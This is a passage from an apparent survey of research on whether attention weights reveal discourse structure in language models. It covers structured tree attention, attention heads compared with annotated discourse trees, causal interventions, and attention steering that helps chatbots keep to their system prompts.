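In *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019) examined the model more closely. They kept the Yelp and debates tasks and added three that seemed more likely to depend on discourse. The first was to distinguish very good science articles in the *New York Times* from typical ones. The second was the same task with articles on similar topics, so that the model could not tell them apart by subject. The third was to score an article above a version with its sentences shuffled.

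They corrected an error in the released code. They also changed it so that each sentence collected information from its possible children instead of its possible parents, so that information would flow up the tree. They trained every model four times with different random starting values. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the four runs in brackets.

| Task | Trees over words and sentences | Tree over sentences removed | Both removed |
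|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 68.23 (0.23) | 68.13 (0.17) | 68.05 (0.13) |
| Debates | 77.81 (1.80) | 81.42 (1.08) | 77.34 (1.79) |
| Writing quality | 82.70 (1.36) | 82.80 (0.94) | 83.16 (1.25) |
| Writing quality, similar topics | 81.11 (0.95) | 79.25 (0.94) | 76.16 (1.25) |
| Sentence order | 94.76 (1.11) | 95.11 (0.42) | 94.68 (0.37) |

The tree over sentences helped on only one task, writing quality with similar topics, and it made the debates predictions worse. Both differences are small. The drop of 3.6 percentage points on debates is about 13 of the 374 test speeches, and the gain in writing quality is about 15 of 794 articles. That gain may also depend on the changes to the model, because Liu and Lapata's original code averaged 79.63 per cent on the task.

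On the other three tasks, the differences were well within the variation between runs. Liu and Lapata reported a single run, and the original code's accuracy on the debates had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so their improvement there could easily have been due to chance.

### Trees with almost no structure

A layer that doesn't improve accuracy could still have learned how texts are organised, so Ferracane and colleagues examined its trees. Very often, the root was one of the first two or last two sentences, and every other sentence was attached directly to it. They called such trees vacuous. The next table gives the share of vacuous trees for their version of the model and for the original code, as well as the average tree height and share of sentences without children for their version.

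| Task | Vacuous trees | Vacuous, original code | Height | Sentences without children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 73% | 68% | 2.0 | 83% |
| Debates | 38% | 40% | 2.8 | 85% |
| Writing quality | 42% | 28% | 2.9 | 96% |
| Writing quality, similar topics | 14% | 21% | 4.0 | 93% |
| Sentence order | 100% | 56% | 2.3 | 89% |

The 100 per cent figure calls for some caution because it falls to 56 per cent with the original code. It also doesn't quite fit the average height of 2.3, since vacuous trees should all have the same height. The general pattern is still clear in both versions. Even where few trees were vacuous, more than nine sentences in ten had no children.

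Ferracane and colleagues suspected that the model was choosing root sentences whose words revealed the label, so they measured which words were more common in root sentences than elsewhere. For Yelp, these included "star", "rating" and "underwhelmed", as well as "uuu", which one prolific reviewer used in place of stars. For the debates, they included "oppose", "thank" and "majority", and the root of one tree was a sentence in which the speaker rose "in opposition" to a bill. For writing quality, the words were "silicon", "venture" and "mp3", which suggested that the model was recognising technology articles rather than good writing. This is why they added the version with similar topics.

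A reviewer's summary or a politician's declared position could reasonably be the root of a discourse tree, but the model's tree had no structure among the remaining sentences. In an RST tree of a speech, a statistic might support an argument that supports the speaker's position. The vacuous tree attaches the statistic and the argument directly to the opening line.

### Deeper trees, still unlike discourse trees

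Ferracane and colleagues then tried to get better trees on the writing-quality task with similar topics. They removed the document-level BiLSTM because they suspected that it already combined information across sentences, so the tree added little. They also passed information up the tree several times, so that a sentence's representation could include information from its children's children. In another version, they replaced the final pooling, which ignores the tree, with a sum weighted by each sentence's probability of being the root.

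For comparison, they ran an automatic RST parser on the same articles, converted its output to dependency trees and merged the units within each sentence. The table gives arc length as a fraction of the document's length.

| Model | Accuracy | Height | Sentences without children | Arc length | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.1% | 4.0 | 93% | 0.40 | 14% |
| BiLSTM removed | 77.8% | 11.5 | 77% | 0.35 | 4% |
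| BiLSTM removed, root-weighted sum | 75.6% | 7.4 | 86% | 0.36 | 3% |
| BiLSTM removed, four passes up the tree | 81.7% | 9.6 | 81% | 0.35 | 3% |
| Parsed discourse trees | – | 25.1 | 57% | 0.06 | 0% |

Removing the BiLSTM made the trees almost three times as high, which supports the suspicion that the BiLSTM had been capturing information the tree was meant to capture. With four passes, the model recovered its accuracy and its trees kept most of the extra height. But the trees were still much shallower than the parser's, and their arcs were more than five times as long. News articles tend to develop from one sentence to the next, whereas the model kept connecting distant sentences to the root. Ferracane and colleagues concluded that a model probably needs some annotated discourse trees to guide it.

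The reference trees come from a parser, which makes mistakes, rather than from human annotators. A more accurate parser might give an average height of 20 or 30, but parsing errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 4.0 against 25.1. The comparison also covers only overall shape, since Ferracane and colleagues did not count how many of the model's arcs matched the parser's. Shape can show that trees are wrong but not that they are right, because attaching each sentence to the one before it would produce deep trees with short arcs without any understanding of the text.

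### Tree attention in summarisation

A model might learn more about discourse structure from summarisation than from predicting a label, because a summary has to select the main points of a text. *Unsupervised Neural Single-Document Summarization of Reviews via Learning Latent Discourse Structure* (2019) treats the summary as the missing root of a tree of sentences. The model learns to generate a parent sentence from its children, so training requires no example summaries.

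*StructSum* (Balachandran, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2020) added Liu and Lapata's tree attention to a model that summarises news. This slightly improved the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with human summaries, from 35.87 to 36.71. A graph linking sentences that mention the same person or thing gave 36.72, and using both gave 36.95. The summaries also copied shorter passages from the articles.

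The trees looked much like those in classification, with an average depth of 2.9 and 88 per cent of sentences without children. Only 29 per cent of their arcs joined sentences that mentioned the same person or thing, and the trees included only 11 per cent of all links between such sentences. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that the trees capture complementary information. The weak overlap could also mean that the arcs carry little meaning, and the comparison has no figure for randomly chosen arcs.

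They also present two articles in which the sentences that contributed to the summary were close to the root. But nearly every sentence is close to the root in trees this shallow. Showing that position matters would require comparing how often summaries draw on sentences at each depth across many articles, or deleting sentences at different depths and seeing how the summary changes.

*Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (2021) instead looks for trees in ordinary self-attention, which isn't forced to form them. The next section covers this approach.

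### Structured attention in dialogue

Conversations have at least two kinds of structure that a model could recover: the order in which speakers do things, and which turns answer which. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues tried to learn both without labels in *Structured Attention for Unsupervised Dialogue Structure Induction* (2020). Their recurrent network compresses a conversation into hidden variables and learns by regenerating the conversation from them.

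For the first kind, Qiu and colleagues used simulated conversations in which a user asks about buses, restaurants, weather or films. Their network assigns each exchange to one of ten states, and CRF attention determines which earlier exchanges the network draws on. The researchers estimated how often each state follows another and compared these transitions with the templates that had generated the conversations. The network with CRF attention came closer to the templates than clustering, a hidden Markov model or the same kind of network with ordinary attention did.

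This is evidence that structured attention helped the network find the stages of a simple conversation. But Qiu and colleagues evaluated the table of transitions between states, not the attention weights, so the result does not show whether the weights are informative. Simulated conversations are also an easy case because they follow a fixed plan.

To find links between turns, Qiu and colleagues used tree attention on Ubuntu technical-support chats, where several people talk at once. Each turn's parent must be an earlier turn. Judged by labels of who was addressing whom, 68.5 per cent of turns had the correct parent. The conversations had seven or eight turns, so random guessing would be right about 37 to 41 per cent of the time if every turn after the first has one correct parent. Always choosing the previous turn might do considerably better than guessing, but they don't report that baseline.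 They note that the labels are imperfect because people in a chatroom answer questions addressed to others.

It is unclear whether the tree requirement contributed anything here. Qiu and colleagues say the layer allows crossing arcs. In that case, if every turn after the first must have exactly one earlier parent, any combination of choices forms a valid tree. The probability of each parent is then a softmax over the earlier turns, the same as ordinary self-attention with one head and a causal mask. However, their appendix gives the inside-outside algorithm, which Liu and Lapata describe as a method for trees without crossing arcs. That would restrict which trees are possible, but it would suit tangled conversations poorly, because the arcs cross if turn 3 answers turn 1 and turn 4 answers turn 2.

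*Dialogue Act Recognition via CRF-Attentive Structured Network* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applied a CRF to a task with labels. The network predicts the dialogue act of every turn, using a chain that takes neighbouring acts into account, since an answer often follows a question. On telephone conversations between strangers, with 42 possible acts, it was 81.3 per cent accurate, compared with 84.0 per cent for human annotators. On recorded meetings, with five possible acts, it was 91.7 per cent accurate. Replacing the structured layer with an ordinary CRF lowered accuracy on the telephone conversations to 79.5 per cent.

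This network recovers a recognised linguistic structure, but it learned that structure from human labels. Chen and colleagues also show the layer's probabilities for one conversation, in which the most strongly weighted path leads to the correct act. The layer's states are the dialogue acts themselves, so these probabilities are close to the prediction itself. They show which labels the network assigns high probability and how the labels fit together, but not which words or earlier turns led to those labels.

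Neither group tested faithfulness. A suitable test for the Ubuntu model would be to delete the turn that the tree gives as the parent and check whether the generated reply changes more than it does after deleting another earlier turn.

### Why validity guarantees so little

The matrix-tree theorem produces the probabilities of valid trees from any set of scores, even those of an untrained network. The formula therefore guarantees that every sentence has one parent and that no chain of arcs forms a loop, so these properties are not evidence of what the model has learned.

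Training also doesn't push the trees towards discourse structure, because it rewards only the correct label or summary. If one sentence reveals a reviewer's opinion, a model can predict the rating without working out how the other sentences relate to it. Unlike RST trees, Liu and Lapata's trees have no named relations on their arcs and use whole sentences as units, so they could not represent the concession and the reason inside the buyer's message about the bike.

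Even a correct discourse tree might not explain the output. Kim and colleagues' question-answering experiment is a useful comparison because its dataset, bAbI, marks the facts needed for each answer. Averaged over the tasks, CRF attention selected exactly the right sequence of facts 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.6 per cent for standard attention, but the two models' answers were about equally accurate, at 81.0 and 81.4 per cent. On a basic deduction task, both always answered correctly, although they selected the right facts in only 89.5 and 59.3 per cent of cases. Kim and colleagues found that one correct fact was often enough to answer. A model can therefore match the annotated reasoning more closely even if its answers don't depend on all of it.

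The single best tree also leaves out most of what the network uses. Ferracane and colleagues stress that the network computes with the arc probabilities, and that the researcher extracts the tree afterwards. In one bAbI question, the most probable sequence of facts was correct but had a probability of only 5.6 per cent, and the next two had about 3.6 per cent each. The network had combined information from all the possible sequences.

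Like ordinary attention, structured attention can also give a large weight to a small value vector. The extracted tree may therefore omit an arc that carried more information than the arcs it shows.

Information can also bypass the tree. The BiLSTM mixes the sentences before the tree layer, and the final pooling includes every sentence's own vector, wherever it sits in the tree. In Ferracane and colleagues' version, a large weight between the root and another sentence means that the root collected information from that sentence. The weight doesn't measure how much the root's own words, such as "I rise in opposition", affected the prediction.

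The vacuous trees might still identify the sentence the model relies on most. If the model predicts a politician's vote mainly from the declaration at the root, the tree is a partly faithful account of the prediction, even though it describes the speech poorly. Researchers could test this by deleting the root sentence and comparing the effect with that of deleting another sentence near the start or end. They could test whether the arcs matter by keeping the trained network fixed and replacing its arc probabilities with those of a random tree or a parsed discourse tree. Ferracane and colleagues' accuracy comparison can't answer either question because they retrained the model without the tree, and a retrained model can learn to do without a layer that the original model depends on.

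## Do the heads of ordinary transformers follow discourse and pragmatic structure?

Liu and Lapata's network produced trees because its attention layer required them. An ordinary transformer has no such constraint, but some of its heads might still learn to connect an answer to its question or a reason to its claim. Researchers have looked for these heads by turning attention weights into discourse trees and comparing the trees with human annotations.

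### Reading a tree from attention in game chats

*Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) used STAC, a collection of chats between players who trade resources in an online game. Annotators had linked each elementary discourse unit to the one it responds to, or to several, as Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) allows. In one chat, Cat asks the others for clay, Thomas answers "none here", and William answers "no". William is presumably responding to Cat's question, even though Thomas's message comes directly before his.

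The model was BART, a 2020 transformer whose encoder has 12 layers of 16 heads, or 192 heads in all. Li and colleagues extracted a tree from one head at a time:

1. They averaged the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of units, which gives one number per pair.
2. They set to zero every link that would make a unit depend on a later one, because speakers cannot respond to something nobody has said yet.
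3. They found the tree with the highest total weight, using an algorithm that does not allow links to cross.

Suppose the averages are 0.30 between Cat's question and Thomas's answer, 0.20 between the question and William's answer, and 0.10 between the two answers. Attaching both answers to the question gives a total of 0.50, while linking each unit to the next gives 0.40, so the algorithm chooses the first tree.

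They then needed to choose a head. Their method without labels scores each head by the average weight on the links of its own tree:

support = (sum of the weights on the tree's links) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of units. In the example, the support is 0.25. Li and colleagues used either the head with the highest average support over all chats or the best-supported head for each chat. The score measures how strongly a head favours its own tree, which need not be the correct one. Their other method uses 10, 30 or 50 annotated chats to find the head whose trees match the annotations best, and then applies that head to new chats.

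Li and colleagues also trained some versions of BART to put shuffled chats back in order, expecting this to teach the model how turns connect. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of annotated links that the method finds. The last column covers the 48 test chats whose annotations form a tree without crossing links.

| Method | All test chats | Tree-shaped chats |
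|---|---|---|
| Link every unit to the previous one | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| BART, one head chosen without labels | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| BART, head chosen on 50 labelled chats | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| BART trained on ordering STAC chats, head chosen per chat without labels | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| The same model, head chosen on 50 labelled chats | 59.3 | 68.1 |
| Best supervised parser | 73.8 | – |

Without labels, the best result beats the rule of linking every unit to the previous one by 0.4 points, or roughly five of the 1,100 or so links in the test chats. Choosing the head on 50 labelled chats raises the gain to 2.5 points, or about 28 links, but only after the extra training on STAC. On tree-shaped chats the gain is 6.1 points, but that is only about 16 of 266 links. Those chats are shorter, and they are the only ones on which the method could get every link right.

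These scores also depend on a person first dividing the chats into units. When a program divided them instead, the best practical method scored 52.2 and the previous-unit rule scored 48.9.

### How much comes from neighbouring units

About 57 per cent of the links in STAC connect neighbouring units, judging by the score of the previous-unit rule, which finds all of these links and no others. The heads identified these links with an accuracy above 80 per cent. Accuracy dropped sharply for links that spanned two or more units, and almost every model failed on links longer than six units, though fewer than 5 per cent of links were that long.

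BART found 20 per cent of the links between non-adjacent units, whether or not it had been trained to order STAC chats. Of the non-adjacent links it proposed, 44 per cent were correct with this training and 41 per cent without it.

We can estimate from these figures how the head reaches its score of 59.3. For every 100 links, it finds about nine distant ones that the simple rule misses, and misses about six neighbouring ones that the rule gets right. About 85 per cent of its correct links are therefore between neighbours. BART's attention agrees with the annotations mostly because people usually respond to whatever came just before.

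The shape of the extracted trees fits this explanation. In chats whose annotated structure was a tree, the extracted trees were closer to chains than the annotated ones, with a greater average height (5.3 against 4.0) and a smaller share of units without children (32 against 46 per cent).

The distant links are the more interesting result, because a head that always attended to the previous unit would miss them. Simple cues might still explain some of them, so a useful comparison would be a rule that links each unit to the most recent question, or to the most recent unit that shares a word with it.

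Other models did no better. DialoGPT, a model trained on conversations, has no separate encoder, so its design resembles that of current chatbots. Its best head scored 56.2, slightly below the previous-unit rule, and the head that Li and colleagues chose without labels scored only 42.7. They used a small version, so the result is weak evidence about large chatbots.

### Heads in models of written text

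The method comes from earlier research on monologue. In *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini trained transformers to select the most important clauses of news articles, then extracted discourse trees from the attention weights between clauses. In a model with six layers of eight heads, one head produced much better trees than the rest. On GUM, a collection of texts from eight genres, its trees contained 34.5 per cent of the annotated links, compared with 19.5 per cent for an average over heads and about 1 per cent for random matrices.

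Random matrices are a weak baseline, because many discourse links connect neighbours in written text as well. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, later tested a simple chain of adjacent units on a newer version of GUM, which matched 41.7 per cent of the links. The summariser's best head would probably have scored lower than that chain.

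It had learned something about distant links, though. Links between neighbours made up 40 per cent of its proposals and about 78 per cent of its correct links, so about two thirds of its proposals for neighbours were right, compared with about 13 per cent of those for distant units. That 13 per cent is far better than guessing, because the texts averaged 107 units.

Huber and Carenini examined BERT and BART's encoder before and after further training on sentiment analysis, inference, summarisation or question answering. These models cannot read a long document at once, so the researchers moved a window through the text one token at a time and averaged the attention weights where the windows overlapped. The table gives the score of the best head in each model before the further training. The constituency columns use the nested spans of Rhetorical Structure Theory instead of dependency trees.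 RST-DT is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated according to that theory.

| Method | Dependency, RST-DT | Dependency, GUM | Constituency, RST-DT | Constituency, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network like BERT | 13.3 | 12.4 | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| BERT | 45.3 | 45.2 | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| BART | 41.7 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 31.8 |
| Chain, or its constituency equivalent | 40.4 | 41.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
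| Supervised parser | 71.2 | 56.7 | 72.0 | 58.6 |

For dependency trees, BERT's best head scored four or five points higher than the chain baseline, and BART's scored higher by about one point or less. Huber and Carenini found that these trees mostly resembled chains.

The constituency results look much stronger, but the constituency equivalent of the chain is a poor baseline. An untrained network scores about 25, so much of the margin over that baseline comes from the procedure that builds the tree. Training adds 9 to 14 points. Part of this gain could come from sentence boundaries, since most annotated trees keep the units of a sentence together. When Xiao and colleagues made random matrices respect sentence boundaries, the matrices' constituency score on RST-DT rose from 58.6 to 74.1, on a different scoring scale. A head that attended mainly within sentences could therefore score much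 higher without representing any relation between sentences.

The heads that matched discourse best were largely the same whatever task the models were fine-tuned on, although the single best head sometimes changed. Huber and Carenini took this to mean that the discourse information is general. But all versions of a model started from the same weights, and fine-tuning may simply have changed these heads little. Xiao and colleagues trained summarisers from different random weights and found one leading head each time, but not always in the same position.

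### The best of 192 heads

When researchers test every head and report the best one, some of its success may be luck. If 192 heads were equally uninformative and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the best would on average score more than five points above the mean. Real heads are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but a fair comparison still has to choose the head on one set of texts and test it on another.

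In Huber and Carenini's untrained network, the median head scored 10.3 on the RST-DT dependency trees and the best scored 13.3. In BERT, the median was 17.4 and the best was 45.3. Luck could hardly produce a gap that large, so some of BERT's heads do differ from the others. But the best head beat the chain by only 4.9 points, and Huber and Carenini had selected it by its score on the same 38 test articles. The GUM test set had only 20 documents.

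Li and colleagues' score of 59.3 does not have this problem, because they chose the head on separate chats and repeated the choice with ten random samples. The best head on the test chats scored only slightly higher, at 59.5. With ten labelled chats instead of 50, the average fell to 57.1 and scores varied widely between samples. On tree-shaped chats, the average was 61.6, just below the previous-unit rule.

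The selection also limits what an ordinary heat map can show. When Li and colleagues averaged the 16 heads of each layer, even the layer they chose using 50 labelled chats scored no more than 56.4. Averaging therefore loses even the small amount of discourse structure in the best head, much as it lost information about sources in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests.

### What a head contains and what the model uses

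Extracting a tree shows that a researcher can decode discourse structure from a head's attention weights, but not that the model uses that structure. Xiao and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the heads that match discourse are also important to the summariser.

Ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, could test whether a dialogue model uses a particular head for discourse. A researcher would first choose the head using one set of annotated chats. They would then disable it on new chats and measure something that depends on discourse structure, such as whether the model still prefers a reply that answers a question from two turns back. They would repeat this with randomly chosen heads, and with a task that does not depend on links between turns. If disabling the chosen head hurts performance more than disabling a random one, and only on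 the discourse task, the model uses that head for discourse.

Researchers have used this design for other tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares selected heads with random heads from outside the selected group. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the five most important heads for school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on those problems by about 41 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for five random heads. Replacing the important heads' outputs with their average instead of zero lowered performance by 36 per cent.

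Disabling a head also changes what later heads attend to. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate this effect from the rest of the head's influence. The researcher records every attention weight during a normal run, then disables the head in a second run that reuses the recorded weights. Later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the information at those positions has changed. Ablation gave similar results with and without the recorded weights.

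*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) shows why tests that disable attention heads need random heads for comparison. It studied ambiguous words in the Pythia language models and selected heads that attend to the words that settle an ambiguity, as "river" does for "bank". Disabling these heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart. But in the larger model, by the end of training, disabling heads from the comparison group did just as much damage, so a head can attend to the right word and still matter no more than heads that don't.

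Even if ablating a head had the expected effect, that would not prove that the head's discourse links caused it, because the head may have other functions. A narrower test would reduce only the attention weight between a unit and its discourse parent and leave the rest of the head intact.

### Causal studies of discourse relations

Two recent studies have intervened in language models to find out how they process discourse relations. Neither started from attention weights.

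Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, gave GPT-2 medium the start of a short text and two possible endings. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is that he goes to the canteen. After "Bob is hungry, but", it is that the canteen is closed. The researchers looked for the connections inside the model that carry this difference. They used activation patching from the "so" run to the "but" run and estimated how far the model's preference moved back towards the canteen visit. Their measure is

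share restored = (preference after replacing the connections) / (preference of the full model on the original text)

where the preference is the score of the original ending minus that of the other one. About 200 connections, or 0.2 per cent of the total, restored around 90 per cent. The same number of random connections restored almost nothing. A set of connections known from another task, working out which person a sentence will mention next, levelled off at about 50 per cent.

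Miao and Kan also took connections they had found with newspaper text and tested them on examples from STAC. A set of 100 restored only about half of the preference, less than on the other collections, but a set of about 200 did nearly as well as connections found on STAC itself. The newspaper-based connections sometimes failed on features of chat such as "yay!" and sentences without a subject.

This is much stronger evidence that a model uses discourse information than a matching tree is. But the connections run through both attention heads and the other layers of the network, and Miao and Kan do not check whether any head gives large weights to related units. The task is also narrow, because a connective such as "so" marks the relation explicitly and the prompt lists both endings. GPT-2 had to be trained on the task first, and it was still right only about 80 per cent of the time. In STAC,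 most of the difficulty is in finding which earlier unit a message responds to, and this task supplies that unit.

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) studied larger models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, without training them on the task. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning." The connective alone does not determine the answer. For example, "so" is followed by "able" when someone studies hard and passes, but by "unable" when someone breaks rules and cannot join the team.

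In early and middle layers, replacing the attention output at the word "so" or "yet" could flip the answer. In later middle layers, replacing it at the last word of the prompt could do the same. In the highest layers, replacement no longer flipped the answer.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained a probe on every head of LLaMA to predict the answer from the head's activity. At the last word, the probes were accurate for most heads after layer 11, including many in layers where the interventions had little effect. Those heads contain the answer, but earlier layers seem to have already determined it. The probes alone would therefore greatly overestimate how many heads help determine the answer. The interventions covered whole layers, so they don't identify which individual heads do.

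The important connections also depended on the prompt. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked connections, 51 per cent were the same with and without worked examples in the prompt. The overlap was only 34 per cent for sentences with negative verbs. A head that matters in one experiment may therefore matter less when the wording changes.

A model that produces correct discourse structures may not get them from the text. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) tests language models trained as discourse parsers, which receive the earlier clauses and the relations between them. Removing information from the input suggested that the parsers relied mainly on these relations and much less on the clauses' content.

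### Pragmatic phenomena

Discourse structure covers only part of how people use language in conversation. The strategies in negotiation systems such as DialoGraph depend on politeness and hints as well as on which turn answers which. There is much less evidence on whether heads in ordinary transformers follow these pragmatic features than on whether they follow discourse structure.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied presupposition, the information a sentence takes for granted, in *When Context Misleads*. For example, "Megan again ate an apple" takes for granted that she had eaten one before. They gave ten language models short Dutch stories in which the presupposition was true or false. In the misleading version, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The models assigned the last "apple" a lower probability than in a coherent story, but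 a higher one than when the earlier text had not mentioned an apple. Human readers show a similar illusion in eye-tracking experiments.

To find the heads involved, Takmaz and colleagues used attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its weights:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log₂ αⱼ

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 bits when one position has all the weight and 2 bits when four positions share it equally. Some heads had different entropy in coherent and incoherent stories. Ablating these heads had effects that carried over from one experiment to another, which Takmaz and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared mechanism.

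This goes further than the tree studies, because it connects a property of the attention weights to an intervention. But entropy doesn't depend on which words get the weight. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the pear has the same entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the apple, if the rest is equally spread. The result therefore doesn't show that any head links "again" to the earlier event it refers to.

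None of the studies in this section tests whether ordinary attention heads follow dialogue acts, implicature (what a speaker implies without saying it), indirect requests, repair (fixing a misunderstanding) or the choice of addressee, though other researchers may have done so. Li and colleagues' trees include links between questions and answers, but the links are unlabelled, so a head scores the same for an answer, a correction or a change of subject. Qiu and colleagues' addressee results came from a purpose-built tree layer rather than ordinary heads.

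An indirect request would make a good test, because its form and function differ. In a trading game, "Do you have any clay?" is usually an offer to trade, but after a player has miscounted their cards it may be a literal question. A researcher could keep the sentence fixed, change the earlier turns so that its function changes, and look for heads whose weights change with the function. If the model uses those heads to interpret the request, disabling them should make it more likely to answer the literal question, while disabling random heads should not.

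## Can a model be controlled by changing its attention weights?

Attention steering changes a model's attention weights while it runs to get a different output. Its most common use is to make a chatbot follow its instructions more closely. It often works, but that doesn't mean the original attention weights explained the original output.

### Chatbots that drift from their instructions

Developers usually set a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, text placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long chat models keep following their system prompts. They made two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message it had received with a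 test question and scored the answer from 0 to 1 with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, covering languages, answer formats, characters, facts to remember and multiple-choice replies.

Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still fell by 10 per cent.

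Li and colleagues suspected that the model attended less to the system prompt as the conversation grew. They tracked the attention mass on the prompt in one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The mass stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If all tokens had equal weights, the mass would decline smoothly instead. For a 50-token prompt, it would be 0.10 at 500 total tokens and 0.05 at 1,000, regardless of whether the user or the model wrote them.

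They explain the steps with a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward layers or normalisation. In this transformer, the vectors of generated words stay close to the directions of the prompt's vectors, while a user's words can introduce new directions. The explanation is suggestive at best for real conversations, because one of the proofs needs more than 32,000 randomly chosen user tokens for vectors with as many dimensions as LLaMA2-70B's, and the model whose attention they plotted has a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

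### Raising attention to the system prompt

Their remedy, split-softmax, replaces the attention mass π on the system prompt with a larger one:

π′ = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

The method multiplies the attention weights inside the prompt by one factor and those outside it by another, so the total is still 1 and the ratios within each group don't change. With k = 0.5, a total weight of 0.10 on the prompt becomes 0.32, and a total of 0.02 becomes 0.14. Smaller values of k have a stronger effect. The method needs no training and acts on every head in every layer.

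Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three improved adherence to the prompt but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it more. For the same drop in MMLU accuracy, split-softmax improved adherence at least as much as the others, though this comparison used only five system prompts in 20 pairings.

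### Did falling attention cause the drift?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that the drift and the fall in attention occur together. Even the evidence for this correlation is weak, because they measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model and attention in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter model.

The success of split-softmax doesn't settle whether the fall in attention causes drift either, because extra attention to a system prompt could strengthen its influence whether or not an earlier fall had weakened it. If the fall were the main cause of drift, correcting it should help most in the later rounds. But with a similar drop in MMLU performance, split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later. This comparison isn't decisive, because repetition also places a fresh copy of the instructions near the reply.

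Imitation is another possible cause of drift. A model that copies the style of the conversation would drift towards the other speaker's instructions, as LLaMA2 did. Attention weights sum to 1, so greater attention to the conversation would also reduce attention to the system prompt. That reduction could therefore be a side effect of imitation. Researchers could test this by lowering attention to the prompt in the first round to its usual eighth-round level. If falling attention causes drift, the model should then drift immediately.

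More recent evidence suggests that conversation length is not the only factor in drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B using the models' activations, the vectors they compute at each layer. They recorded activations while each model played many characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while it answered as its usual assistant self. They used the average difference between the two as a direction for measuring how close a model is to its default character.

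The models stayed near that default during coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks, but moved away from it when users disclosed strong emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. A fall in attention that depended only on the number of turns couldn't explain this difference. But the fall might also vary with the subject, and Lu and colleagues studied drift from a character learned in training, which may differ from drift away from written instructions. They reduced harmful or bizarre replies by keeping activations within a normal range along this direction, without editing any attention weights.

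### How attention steering works

Most steering methods add a number B to the attention scores of a chosen span, such as an instruction, before the softmax. If the span's attention mass was w, it becomes

w′ = w eᴮ / (w eᴮ + 1 − w)

Adding 2 to the span's attention scores multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.39, before the softmax normalizes the weights. A mass of 0.10 becomes 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.900), or about 0.45, and the mass on everything else falls from 0.90 to 0.55.

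PASTA (post-hoc attention steering, 2023) changes only selected heads. It finds them by steering one head at a time on sample tasks, which takes many runs of the model. In those heads, it lowers the scores outside the span, typically by 4.6, which has the same effect as raising the span's scores by 4.6.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which acts on all heads but only where the span's attention mass is below a target. It sets B to the logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current mass, so the boost is large when the span gets almost no attention and zero when it already has enough. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proposed InstABoost, which adds the same constant in every head and layer.

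The table shows the new attention mass on a span in a single head. It uses the typical setting for PASTA, a target of 0.1 for SpotLight, a constant of 2 for InstABoost and k = 0.5 for split-softmax.

| Original mass | PASTA, selected head | SpotLight | InstABoost | Split-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

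SpotLight ends slightly below its target in the first row because the softmax rescales the weights after the boost.

### Effects on instruction following

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43 per cent of prompts without steering, 44 per cent with PASTA and 51 per cent with SpotLight. SpotLight raised all seven models' scores, while PASTA lowered Mistral 7B's score from 35 to 32 per cent.

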